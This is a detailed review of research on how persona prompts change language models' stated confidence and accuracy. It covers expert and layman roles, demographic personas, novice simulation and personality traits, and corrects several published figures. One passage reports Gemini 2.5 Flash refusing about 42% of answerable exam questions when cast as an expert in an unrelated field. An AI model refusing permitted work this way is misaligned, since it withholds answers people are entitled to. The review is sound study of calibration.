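In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to estimate how many science questions an expert, a layman and a randomly chosen person would get right. The models gave higher estimates for the expert and lower ones for the layman, although they answered about equally well in every role. This result looks like the first worked example, in which a persona changes the confidence but not the answers. It is harder to interpret because the models answered the questions as the persona and then estimated someone else's score. A second experiment, on personas of different gender, race and age, avoids this problem.

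### The human experiment behind the design

The design comes from *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008), which separated three things that psychologists had all called overconfidence. Overestimation means thinking you did better than you did. Overplacement means thinking you did better relative to other people than you did. Overprecision means being too certain that a belief is accurate. A researcher who asks how sure someone is of a single answer cannot tell overestimation from overprecision, because a person who is too certain of an answer also overestimates their chance of being right. Moore and Healy therefore asked people to estimate their score on a whole quiz.

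Their 82 participants each took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions, a third of them easy, a third medium and a third hard. Before and after each quiz, they estimated their own score and that of a randomly selected earlier participant, and they earned money for accurate estimates as well as for good scores. Moore and Healy measured overplacement as

$$(E[X_i] - E[X_j]) - (x_i - x_j)$$

where $E[X_i]$ and $E[X_j]$ are the scores a participant expects for herself and for the other person, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the real scores. If she expects 8 for herself and 6 for the other person, and both in fact got 7, she overplaces herself by 2 points. The table gives the averages after each quiz, before participants saw the correct answers.

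| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people thought they had done better than they really had, but also worse than others. On easy quizzes they made both errors in the opposite direction. Moore and Healy explain this by supposing that people start with an expectation and adjust it in light of imperfect evidence:

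$$\text{estimate} = w\,m + (1-w)\,s$$

Here $m$ is the score a person expected before the quiz, $s$ is the score that taking it suggests, and $w$ is the weight on $m$, between 0 and 1. People know less about how others did, so $w$ is larger when they estimate someone else's score. Suppose, with invented figures, that $m$ is 5 and that $w$ is 0.2 for oneself and 0.4 for others. After a hard quiz with $s = 1$, a person estimates 1.8 for herself and 2.6 for the other participant. After an easy quiz with $s = 9$, the estimates are 8.2 and 7.4, so she places herself higher even though the formula doesn't assume vanity.

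### Questions, models and the AFCE method

Xu and colleagues replaced the trivia with multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a 57-subject benchmark. The expert questions came from GPQA, a benchmark written by people who had a PhD or were working towards one. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all released between February and May 2024.

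Each prompt contained ten questions, like a quiz in the human experiment. Xu and colleagues suspected that producing answers interferes with judging confidence, so their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE), uses two separate prompts. In one, the model answers the ten questions with option letters only. In the other, it sees the same questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10. If the model estimates 7 and gets 6 right, its confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 60%.

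One estimate for ten questions provides less information than ten separate ratings. An estimate of 7 out of 10 doesn't identify which three answers are likely to be wrong, so it cannot help a reviewer decide which ones to check. There are also few estimates to average. The appendix lists 100 questions for GPQA biology, but GPT-4o's mean confidence of 72.9% and accuracy of 65.7% are consistent with 70 questions in seven batches, in which case the mean confidence is based on only seven estimates.

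Asking for confidence before the model has answered also changes what it estimates. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a model will solve a question, given only the question, from the probability that a particular answer is right, given the model's reasoning and the answer. With AFCE, the model estimates the first, which is close to what Yang and colleagues call the model's success rate on a question.

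### How much AFCE improves calibration

Xu and colleagues compared AFCE with five other methods. In the simplest, the model gives an answer and a confidence figure for each question. In another, based on the human quizzes, the model gives ten answers and one overall estimate in response to a single prompt.

The main results table contains an error. In every row, the average expected calibration error (ECE) printed for Claude 3 Sonnet belongs to GPT-4o, and the one printed for GPT-4o belongs to Claude. Averaging the nine question sets again gives these figures, in points:

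| Method | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence for each question | 27.0 | 33.2 | 23.2 |
| Ten answers and one estimate together | 24.7 | 38.7 | 17.9 |
| AFCE | 14.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 |

AFCE cut GPT-4o's average ECE from 23.2 to 13.2, or 43%, compared with the simplest method. Xu and colleagues write in their text that the cut was 58.4%, but that is the figure for Claude, whose average fell from 33.2 to 13.8. The error doesn't affect the ranking, since AFCE still has the lowest average for all three models.

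The second row is the fairer comparison for the idea behind AFCE, because both methods use one estimate per ten questions and differ mainly in whether the model answers in the same prompt. By that comparison, separating confidence estimation from answering lowered the ECE by about 25 points in Claude, 10 in Llama and 5 in GPT-4o. The benefit also depends on which method AFCE replaces. Asking Claude for several possible answers, with a probability for each, gave an average ECE of 16.3, not much worse than AFCE.

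Most of the improvement came from hard questions. On the three GPQA sets, GPT-4o's average ECE was 37.3 with the simplest method and 15.7 with AFCE. On the high-school sets, it fell only from 12.0 to 10.1. On college biology, where Llama got 90% of the questions right, AFCE raised its ECE from 1.4 to 17.1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may cause underconfidence on easy tasks.

A method that only lowered every estimate would produce a similar pattern, and this may be most of what happened with Llama and Claude, whose estimates hardly varied with difficulty. GPT-4o's estimates did become more sensitive to difficulty. Its mean confidence ranged from 99% on high-school biology, where it got 95% right, to 51% on GPQA chemistry, where it got 38% right. When it answered and estimated in the same prompt, its confidence on the chemistry questions was 69%. The effect was larger on 100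 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, where GPT-4o's mean confidence fell from 87% with the simplest method to 25% with AFCE, while its accuracy rose from 31% to 36%.

Newer models may not benefit in the same way. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared confidence before and after answering in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models. Confidence stated after answering was usually better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The differences were mostly modest, and the largest were in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal how hard it is. Kale asked for a probability on each question rather than a count out of ten, so the two findings could both be correct. But there is little reason to assume that a current model predicts its own accuracy better before it has tried to answer.

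### Higher estimates for experts, lower for laymen

For the persona experiment, Xu and colleagues used AFCE with an "expert", a "layman" and a "randomly chosen person". They compared the confidence gap for each role with the model's gap when it estimated its own performance:

$$O = (C_{\text{role}} - A_{\text{role}}) - (C_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{self}})$$

$C$ is confidence and $A$ is accuracy. The following figures are made up to show how the score works.

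| | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Score $O$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model itself | 80% | 70% | +10 | |
| Expert | 95% | 71% | +24 | +14 |
| Layman | 45% | 69% | −24 | −34 |

Xu and colleagues call a positive score "overplacement" towards the role. Moore and Healy's formula has the opposite sign because it subtracts the other person's figures from one's own. In Moore and Healy's terms, this model underplaces itself by 14 points relative to the expert.

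In the real experiment, all three models had clearly positive scores for the expert and negative scores for the layman. Llama and GPT-4o also had negative scores for the randomly chosen person, while Claude's score was closer to zero. The sizes of these effects appear only in charts. Xu and colleagues describe accuracy as relatively consistent across personas. This broadly agrees with *Principled Personas* (2025), in which expert personas improved performance or made no significant difference on 78–100% of tasks, depending on the model.

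### A question about someone else

The prompts in the appendix do not match this description of a model adopting a persona throughout. To measure accuracy, the researchers told the model "You are a {role}" and asked for its answers. To measure confidence, they told it that "A is an {role} in {subject}" and asked how many questions A could answer correctly, "after considering A's ability". In the layman condition, for example, the model therefore answered the questions as a layman but estimated another layman's score.

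A higher estimate for an expert than for a layman is then not a sign of bias, because physics experts know more physics than laymen. Whether the estimates are too high or too low depends on how real experts and laymen would score, but the experiment compares the estimates with the model's own accuracy. Suppose real laymen would get 30% of the questions in the made-up example right. The estimate of 45% would then be 15 points too high, and the layman's score would change from −34 to +5. With the same estimates, the model would appear to overrate laymen slightly.

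Moore and Healy's formula avoids this by subtracting the real difference between two people's scores. In the persona experiment, both scores come from the same model and are about equal, so the accuracy terms nearly cancel. The result is close to $C_{\text{role}} - C_{\text{self}}$, the estimate for the role minus the estimate for the model itself.

The switch from "you" to "A" could also affect the estimates. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models possible answers to MMLU questions, either as the model's own response or as part of the user's message. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own, depending on the measure of confidence. The gap varied widely between models. When asked for a percentage, Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative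 of the Llama model in the persona experiment, was only 1.5 points more confident in its own answers, while Qwen3 30B was 35 points more confident.

Those models were rating finished answers, so the figures cannot be used to correct AFCE. But they suggest that the estimate for a randomly chosen person could be low partly because the question is about someone else. The difference between expert and layman is safer to interpret because both estimates concern A.

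A direct test would use "You are a layman in physics" in both prompts and ask about A as a separate condition. If only the estimate about A fell, the model would be predicting that laymen do worse without becoming less confident in its own answers. If its confidence in its own answers fell too, the assigned role would have changed the confidence it reports. Only the second result would count against scalar invariance. The published experiment shows that these three models predict experts will do better than laymen, but not how far a model's confidence in its own answers falls when it is told to be a layman.

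### Gender, race and age

In the demographic experiment, the model reads the same persona, "You are a {race} {gender} in the {age} age group", before it answers the questions and again before it estimates how many it can get right. Xu and colleagues used four racial groups, three genders and four age groups. They measured the confidence gap, and because accuracy barely changed, most of the variation in the gap came from confidence.

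| | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Least confident as female | Least confident as female | Almost no difference |
| Race | Most underconfident as Asian | Most underconfident as White or Asian | Small differences |
| Age | More underconfident at 18–24 and 55+ | More underconfident at 18–24 and 55+ | Small differences |

Xu and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about Asian personas. They write in the introduction that an Asian persona is more confident than personas of other races, but in their results Llama is most underconfident as an Asian persona, and Claude is more underconfident as an Asian or White persona than as a Black or Hispanic one. The conclusion also lists Asian personas among those that make models underconfident, so the introduction is probably wrong. Xu and colleagues call the differences stereotypical, and lower confidence for women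 does fit a familiar stereotype. Lower confidence for Asian personas on science questions is harder to explain this way because the common stereotype is that Asian students are good at science, although a stereotype of modesty would fit.

Llama and Claude were underconfident with every demographic persona, but the personas may not be the cause. The measure does not subtract the model's gap without a persona, and AFCE by itself can make a model underconfident on easy questions. The differences between groups are more informative because the method was the same for every group.

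The same problem affects the appendix results for two additional models, Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B. Both had higher gaps for every group, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of greater bias. But a gap that is high for every group indicates general overconfidence, while bias would appear as a difference between groups. Both models were also overconfident without a persona. On GPQA physics, their AFCE estimates averaged 72% and 71%, while their accuracies were 34% and 36%.

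The appendix gives only one template for the demographic prompts, so it is also hard to judge how much of the variation between groups would persist if the wording changed. Other details of the prompt clearly matter, since putting five questions in each batch instead of ten raised GPT-4o's average confidence by 8 or 9 points on four of the nine question sets. Xu and colleagues saw no substantial difference in AFCE's performance, and it remained better calibrated on average than answering and estimating in one prompt. But a shift of 8 points would matter when comparing personas.

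*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) found a weaker demographic effect when it gave a questionnaire on cultural values to JEV, a model that returns decisions without writing text, under matched Saudi and American personas. JEV was slightly less confident as a Saudi, but the difference was consistent in only some of the eight ways of posing the questions. It was also less confident when prompted in Arabic than in English. Questions about values have no correct answer, so the study measures confidence but not calibration.

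### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the expert and layman experiment or the demographic one on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work, *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), assigned models personality traits instead of levels of expertise.

The comparison with people is better tested. Moore worked on *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11 models. Averaged over all the question sets, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. The models then stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the correct probability came from official life tables. For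 the 1-year range, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Like Moore and Healy's students, the models were overconfident on the hardest task and underconfident on the easiest.

The pattern was much weaker in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Michael and colleagues also measured how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty. The slope was 0.60 for GPT-4o, 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 0 means no increase. The nearly flat estimates that Xu and colleagues found in Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet are therefore not typical of all language models. Michael and colleagues assigned no personas,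 so it is unclear whether an expert role would still raise the confidence of a model that judges difficulty this well.

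## Whether accuracy stays the same under expert and novice personas

The first worked example assumed that a model gets the same 60 questions right whether it answers as an expert or as a novice. Xu and colleagues found roughly this, and in most studies an expert role adds little or nothing to accuracy. Novice personas have less predictable effects. Some leave accuracy unchanged, while others reduce the number of right answers by a quarter, in which case part of the novice's lower confidence is justified.

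### Expert, layperson and toddler prompts

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) compared twelve prompts on exam questions. One was a baseline without a persona. Eight assigned the model the persona of a world-class expert in a field such as physics, law or history. The other three assigned personas with little knowledge: a layperson with no special training, a young child who "thinks they understand the world but sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

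The researchers used the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science benchmark, and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. They asked each question 25 times under each prompt, which gave 4,950 answers per prompt and model on GPQA Diamond.

No expert persona reliably raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond in any model, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, none reliably helped five of the six models. Five expert personas did modestly improve the accuracy of the sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the engineering expert adding 8.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gains, and Basil and colleagues suspect the improvement is specific to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

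The three low-knowledge personas often lowered accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, all three did so in o4-mini, and the toddler did so in GPT-4o. On MMLU-Pro, the toddler and the layperson lowered accuracy in Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one case, though, the young child raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 9.8 points. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, a later summary of the experiment, describes the toddler prompt as consistently harmful but the layperson's effect as varying by model. The effect is therefore least clear for the layperson, the persona closest to the novice in a confidence study.

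The experiment could easily have missed small effects. The confidence interval for the young child persona's gain ran from 2.9 to 16.4 points. Asking each question 25 times measures accuracy on that question more precisely, but the test still had only 198 questions. If the other intervals were about as wide, the experiment would usually have missed a true change of three or four points.

Two of the low-knowledge prompts also describe more than a lack of knowledge. The toddler prompt supplies a false belief, and the young child prompt describes a child who is overconfident. In a study of confidence, the child prompt might raise the model's stated confidence while its accuracy fell.

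Refusals also complicate the comparison. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 runs per question, or 42%, usually saying it lacked the relevant expertise. Counting refusals as wrong answers lowers accuracy even if the model knows the answer, while excluding them means the personas are no longer compared on the same questions. A comparison of confidence across personas should therefore report the refusal rate separately.

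### How much of a lower confidence score is justified

Let $\Delta C$ be the change in mean stated confidence when a model takes on a persona, and $\Delta A$ the change in accuracy. The confidence gap then changes by

$$\Delta G = \Delta C - \Delta A$$

In the following made-up example, a novice persona lowers stated confidence by 20 points.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
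| Default | 80% | 70% | +10 |
| Novice, accuracy unchanged | 60% | 70% | −10 |
| Novice, accuracy lower | 60% | 58% | +2 |

Suppose a model is 70% accurate and 80% confident on average, and a novice persona lowers its confidence to 60%. If accuracy stays at 70%, the persona turns an overconfident model into an underconfident one. If accuracy drops to 58%, then 12 of the 20 points of lost confidence match a real loss of accuracy, and the other 8 reduce the model's overconfidence from 10 points to 2. A researcher who measured accuracy only without a persona would wrongly report that this novice is underconfident by 10 points. Researchers therefore have to calculate the confidence gap from each persona's own accuracy, as Xu and colleagues' score does.

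Confidence can fall by the right amount on average without falling more on the answers that got worse. Suppose the model answers 100 questions, and the novice persona turns 12 of its 70 right answers into wrong ones. If confidence falls by 20 points on every question, it falls as much on the 58 answers that are still right as on the 12 new mistakes, so the score doesn't help a reviewer find those mistakes.

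Basil and colleagues found that a persona could strongly raise or lower accuracy on individual questions even when its effect on average accuracy was close to zero. Calibration and AUROC both depend on which answers are right, so researchers have to grade the answers again under each persona.

### Expert personas in other studies

The 2023 study with 162 personas, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, reached a similar conclusion with older models. It used 2,410 questions from 26 MMLU subjects, and its final version covers four families of open models. No persona did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, were only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than other roles, though the difference was statistically significant.

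The same study found that accuracy would rise considerably if one could pick the best persona for each question. Some of that gain comes from choosing in hindsight. If ten personas each had an independent one-in-ten chance of answering a question correctly, at least one would be right 65% of the time. The researchers also tried to predict the best persona in advance, including with trained classifiers, and most of their methods did little better than picking one at random.

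*Principled Personas* tested whether details irrelevant to the task affect accuracy. It assigned nine open models personas with one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours. Depending on the model and the kind of detail, the worst name or colour significantly lowered accuracy on 14–59% of the 27 tasks, by almost 30 points in the most extreme case. Here too, choosing the worst persona after seeing the results can exaggerate the effect, but a regression over all the names and colours still showed a significant, much smaller average loss. If an experiment introduces its novice as "Gustavo, a new intern" and its expert as "Dr Larissa", a difference in accuracy could therefore come from the names rather than the ranks.

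In that study, accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points with each education level from "uneducated" to graduate, or about 3.5 points over the whole range. For the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy followed the expected order, rising with education, on more than half of the tasks. The Qwen models mostly showed no clear relationship between education and accuracy, and the two main Qwen models in the 162-persona study were also insensitive to every role.

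Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, reported a clearer loss of accuracy. They tested six models with twelve personas, each in minimal, short and long versions. Overall accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the minimal version and 66.3% with the long one. If an expert prompt lowers accuracy by 3.6 points and raises stated confidence by 10 points, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows by 13.6 points.

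Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to the type of task. MMLU questions mostly require recalling facts learned in initial training. Following a format, matching a tone or refusing a harmful request depends more on later training, which also teaches a model to respond to role instructions. They suggest that a persona strengthens these later skills and interferes with recall. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks scored out of ten, long expert personas raised the information extraction score by 0.65 and lowered the coding score by the same amount. A "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%.

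The difference between recall and instruction-following cannot be the whole explanation, because the 162-persona study also used MMLU and found that most roles had no significant effect. But its prompts were a few words long, and Hu and colleagues found the biggest loss with the longest prompts. They also found larger losses in models with more training on system prompts. Losses of three to five points are also too small for an experiment like *Playing Pretend* to detect reliably.

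Sometimes a persona prompt helps for reasons unrelated to expertise. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), all ten personas raised the accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B, by between 8.1 and 12.8 points. The professor persona helped most, but even the least helpful one produced most of that gain, so something in the prompt other than the identity was probably responsible. The larger LLaMA 3.3 70B lost accuracy with personas. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern to the smaller model's in two models trained on the output of the reasoning model R1. Every persona, whatever its field, improved both models' scores on reasoning, coding and science. Researchers who compared an expert persona only with no persona would wrongly attribute such gains to expertise.

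### Pretending not to know

A novice persona can lower accuracy only if the model withholds knowledge it has. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "competence paradox" in which a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so its expert knowledge continues to shape its answers when it plays a beginner. Whether the model withholds that knowledge depends strongly on the wording of the prompt.

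Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, asked seven models to solve school mathematics problems as a strong or a weak student. One-sentence descriptions of the student made no difference to the output. The researchers therefore wrote long prompts that listed the weak student's difficulties, including a lack of confidence, and told the model to make realistic mistakes. The percentages of right answers, averaged over three runs on 100 problems, were:

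| Model | No persona | Strong student | Weak student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7 | 78.7 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 78.0 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 94.0 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 97.0 | 79.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 97.7 | 74.0 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 |

According to the paper's introduction, most models lose less than 5%, but in the table this is true of only three of the seven. The reasoning model o1 got 99% right as the weak student, even though its written reasoning sounded clearly different from the strong student's. Lower stated confidence in the weak role would therefore have been unjustified for o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 25 points, so a similar drop in its confidence would have been appropriate.

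Deliberate mistakes also make a confidence score ambiguous. The prompt told the model to comment on how it was showing the student's weakness, and in the paper's sample response the model labels its own faulty sum as a careless error. If asked how sure it is, such a model could report either the chance that its answer is right, which is close to zero for a deliberate mistake, or how sure the student would feel. A study of novice personas has to specify in the prompt which of these the model should report.

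Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026), in *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, compared ways of telling a model what it should not know. They assigned three small reasoning models six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher, and gave them 1,568 multiple-choice questions from elementary school to A-level, the British school-leaving exams. The table shows the percentage of questions above the role's level that the models answered correctly, averaged over the roles.

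| Prompt | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 84.4 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| Role with a description of its abilities and style | 83.0 | 87.3 | 80.8 |
| Role with an instruction to guess at random above its level | 66.7 | 73.3 | 78.6 |
| Role with an instruction to answer "idk" above its level | 37.2 | 43.4 | 80.2 |

In the kindergartener description, the child knew no algebra and was supposed to sound uncertain when a problem was hard. Such descriptions hardly affected accuracy. Lower stated confidence would be least justified in this case, because the model is instructed to sound uncertain but its answers are about as accurate as before.

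When told to guess, all three models scored far above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A model that followed the instruction only in its stated confidence, by reporting 25% for every answer, would be underconfident by 42 to 54 points.

The "idk" prompt caused the largest accuracy losses among these four, but "idk" counted as a wrong answer, so much of the decline may reflect abstention rather than worse answers. OLMo followed almost none of these instructions. Because it rarely mentioned its role while reasoning, the researchers also tried starting its response with a reminder of the role. Its accuracy then fell to 24.9% on questions above the role's level, but it also fell from 88.1% to 51.1% on questions within that level.

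### Stronger models and training on checkable answers

Capable models often keep their full ability when the persona is only a short description. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) gave models a reading test that Norwegian fifth-graders had taken, with a prompt saying that the student they were playing might not always answer correctly. The pupils averaged 68.7% correct, while the stronger models, including GPT-5.4, approached 98%.

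In *Two-Faced Social Agents*, Suresh (2025) gave three models 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Each model answered as 15 students from poorer, middle-income and richer families, under three levels of exam stress. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got every question right as every student. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 95% as the poorer students and 91% as the richer ones, a difference of about one question per student. This reverses the usual pattern in real SAT results. The difference in Claude appeared again in a larger run with 45 students and 54 questions.

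GPT-5's perfect scores show that a student's background did not make it fail easy questions, but its accuracy might still drop on questions near the limit of its ability, where a persona could do more harm. The backgrounds also described family income and schooling, not mathematical skill. However, all three models changed their answers to questions about money, risk and careers to fit the student's background. A persona can therefore affect judgements that have no single right answer without changing answers to mathematics questions, and stated confidence could behave more like those judgements.

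Model strength doesn't explain everything, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the weak student far more convincingly than the less capable GPT-3.5-turbo. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) propose in *PerMix-RLVR* that training matters. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model only when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. This encourages correct answers whatever style the prompt asks for. They measured stability across 16 personas by dividing a model's lowest accuracy by its highest. Qwen3 models, which had this kind of training directly or learned from models that did, were more stable on mathematics than Llama models. They also seemed less convincing when playing a child. A judge model found Llama 3.1 8B more like a kindergartener than the much larger Qwen3 32B in 50% of comparisons, and less like one in 33%.

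This explanation gets weaker support from an experiment in which Oh and colleagues trained the same starting model in different ways. On a set of competition problems, ordinary training with verifiable rewards raised stability only from 0.62 to 0.68, while adding a random persona to each training prompt raised it to 0.82. So rewarding right answers may help a little, but rewarding them under many personas helps more. High accuracy also raises stability by itself. A persona that doubles the error rate from 2% to 4% gives a stability of 0.98, while one that doubles it from 30% to 60% gives 0.57.

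### Expert roles in open-ended answers

On open-ended questions, expert roles have a clearer effect, mostly on style and depth. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions in six fields, with and without an expert role. A second model scored the answers from 1 to 5. With a role matched to each question, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy hardly changed, at 4.05 without a role and 4.01 with one. The role slightly improved the overall score on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, and lowered it on requests to explain a concept.

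In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from real conversations in which people had assigned the model a role, and ran each task with and without the role. The role raised expert depth by 18 to 20 points out of 100 in four Qwen3.5 models and by 8 points in GPT-5.4, but did not change it in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect on the correctness of the content is uncertain because its direction depended on which model judged the answers.

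All eight models became worse at following explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a list of forbidden words. The share of answers that met every requirement fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program checked the requirements, so this result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Interpreting a confidence score requires knowing what counts as a right answer, because a response can have sound medical content but the wrong number of sentences.

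When given a role, most of the models also included slightly more unsupported details, such as statistics and names of institutions. Ji and colleagues attribute this to longer answers because the difference disappeared when they adjusted for length. Each added detail is another claim that can be wrong, so a single percentage for a whole answer covers more claims with the expert role than without it.

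Xiao and colleagues observed that role-prompted answers often contained more caveats and hedging, especially when giving advice, so an expert role doesn't always make the text sound more certain. The same prompt could raise the confidence percentage a model states while making its wording more cautious. Researchers might therefore reach opposite conclusions about the expert's confidence depending on whether they judge it from the wording or ask for a number.

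## Confidence in single judgements under personality and reader personas

Xu and colleagues had models give one estimate for each batch of ten questions. Two studies from 2026 instead collected a confidence score for every answer, which makes it possible to check whether a persona lowers confidence mainly on wrong answers or on all answers. One study assigned models personalities, such as an anxious or a careless one, and the other assigned them the outlooks of 31 readers, including a literary critic, a nurse and a pirate.

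### Search results judged under ten personalities

*Judging with Personality and Confidence* tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3, on a routine task in search engine research. Each model read a query and a passage and labelled the passage's relevance from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). A second prompt showed the model its label and asked how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that the label was correct. The researchers counted a label as correct if it matched the one from human assessors. The 15,523 passages came from three public collections.

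The personas were based on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait had a high and a low version, and a default condition had no personality instruction. A language model wrote the instructions, which describe the highly neurotic persona as often anxious and tell it to voice its doubts. They describe the persona low in conscientiousness as disliking schedules and leaving tasks until the last minute. The persona applied to both the label and the confidence score.

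Even the default condition included a role, because the confidence prompt in every condition called the model "an expert in evaluating the relevance of text passages". The study therefore measures the effect of adding a personality to an expert role, and its low-conscientiousness persona is closer to a careless expert than to a novice.

### Separate scores for overconfidence and underconfidence

The study used three measures from Sakai, in *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (2024). If $\bar{c}_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}$ are the mean confidence on right and wrong answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, they simplify to

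$$R_O = 1-\bar{c}_{\text{wrong}} \qquad R_U = \bar{c}_{\text{right}} \qquad \text{HMR} = \frac{2R_O R_U}{R_O+R_U}$$

$R_O$ is high when the model has little confidence in its wrong answers, and $R_U$ is high when it has a lot of confidence in its right ones. HMR, the harmonic mean of rewards, is low if either is low. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give an HMR of 0.18, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5.

Sakai wanted a measure that always gets worse when confidence rises on a wrong answer or falls on a right one. ECE lacks this property because it averages confidence within bins. In one of Sakai's examples, a bin holds three answers at 40% confidence, two of them right. Raising the wrong answer to 60% brings the bin's mean confidence closer to its accuracy of 67%. ECE over all nine answers then improves from 0.178 to 0.156, although the model is more confident in a mistake. HMR correctly worsens, falling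 from 0.557 to 0.489.

But HMR does not measure calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its HMR is only 0.42. If it always stated 50%, its HMR would be 0.5, higher than any of the five models achieved in the default condition. An overconfident model can also raise its HMR by lowering every score. Subtracting 30 points from all of GPT-4o's default scores on the LLMJudge collection would raise its HMR from 0.289 to 0.540, well above the 0.327 it reached with its best persona. A persona that improves HMR may therefore achieve no more than subtracting a constant from every score would.

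The two rewards can also be combined into a more useful figure, $R_O + R_U - 1$, which equals the mean confidence on right answers minus the mean confidence on wrong ones. This difference stays the same when a persona shifts every score by the same amount.

### Results for careless, careful and anxious personas

The researchers tested three of the models with and without an instruction to work step by step, and the other two only without it. Across the three collections, this gives 24 comparisons between each persona and the default. The low-conscientiousness persona had a better $R_O$ and HMR than the default in all 24. High neuroticism also reduced confidence in wrong answers in most models, but not consistently in DeepSeek-v3.

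The table shows results for the LLMJudge collection from prompts that omit the instruction to work in steps. Agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when the model matches human labels as often as chance would predict and 1 when it always matches them.

| Model | Persona | Agreement | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Difference | HMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Default | 0.306 | 93.2 | 82.9 | +10.3 | 0.289 |
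| | Low conscientiousness | 0.297 | 94.0 | 82.2 | +11.8 | 0.299 |
| | High neuroticism | 0.318 | 93.6 | 80.2 | +13.4 | 0.327 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Default | 0.262 | 86.7 | 76.0 | +10.7 | 0.376 |
| | Low conscientiousness | 0.250 | 74.9 | 69.2 | +5.7 | 0.437 |
| | High neuroticism | 0.269 | 37.5 | 55.9 | −18.4 | 0.406 |
| Llama-3-70B | Default | 0.204 | 93.2 | 79.0 | +14.2 | 0.343 |
| | Low conscientiousness | 0.148 | 89.4 | 70.8 | +18.6 | 0.440 |
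| | High conscientiousness | 0.185 | 95.1 | 84.0 | +11.1 | 0.273 |
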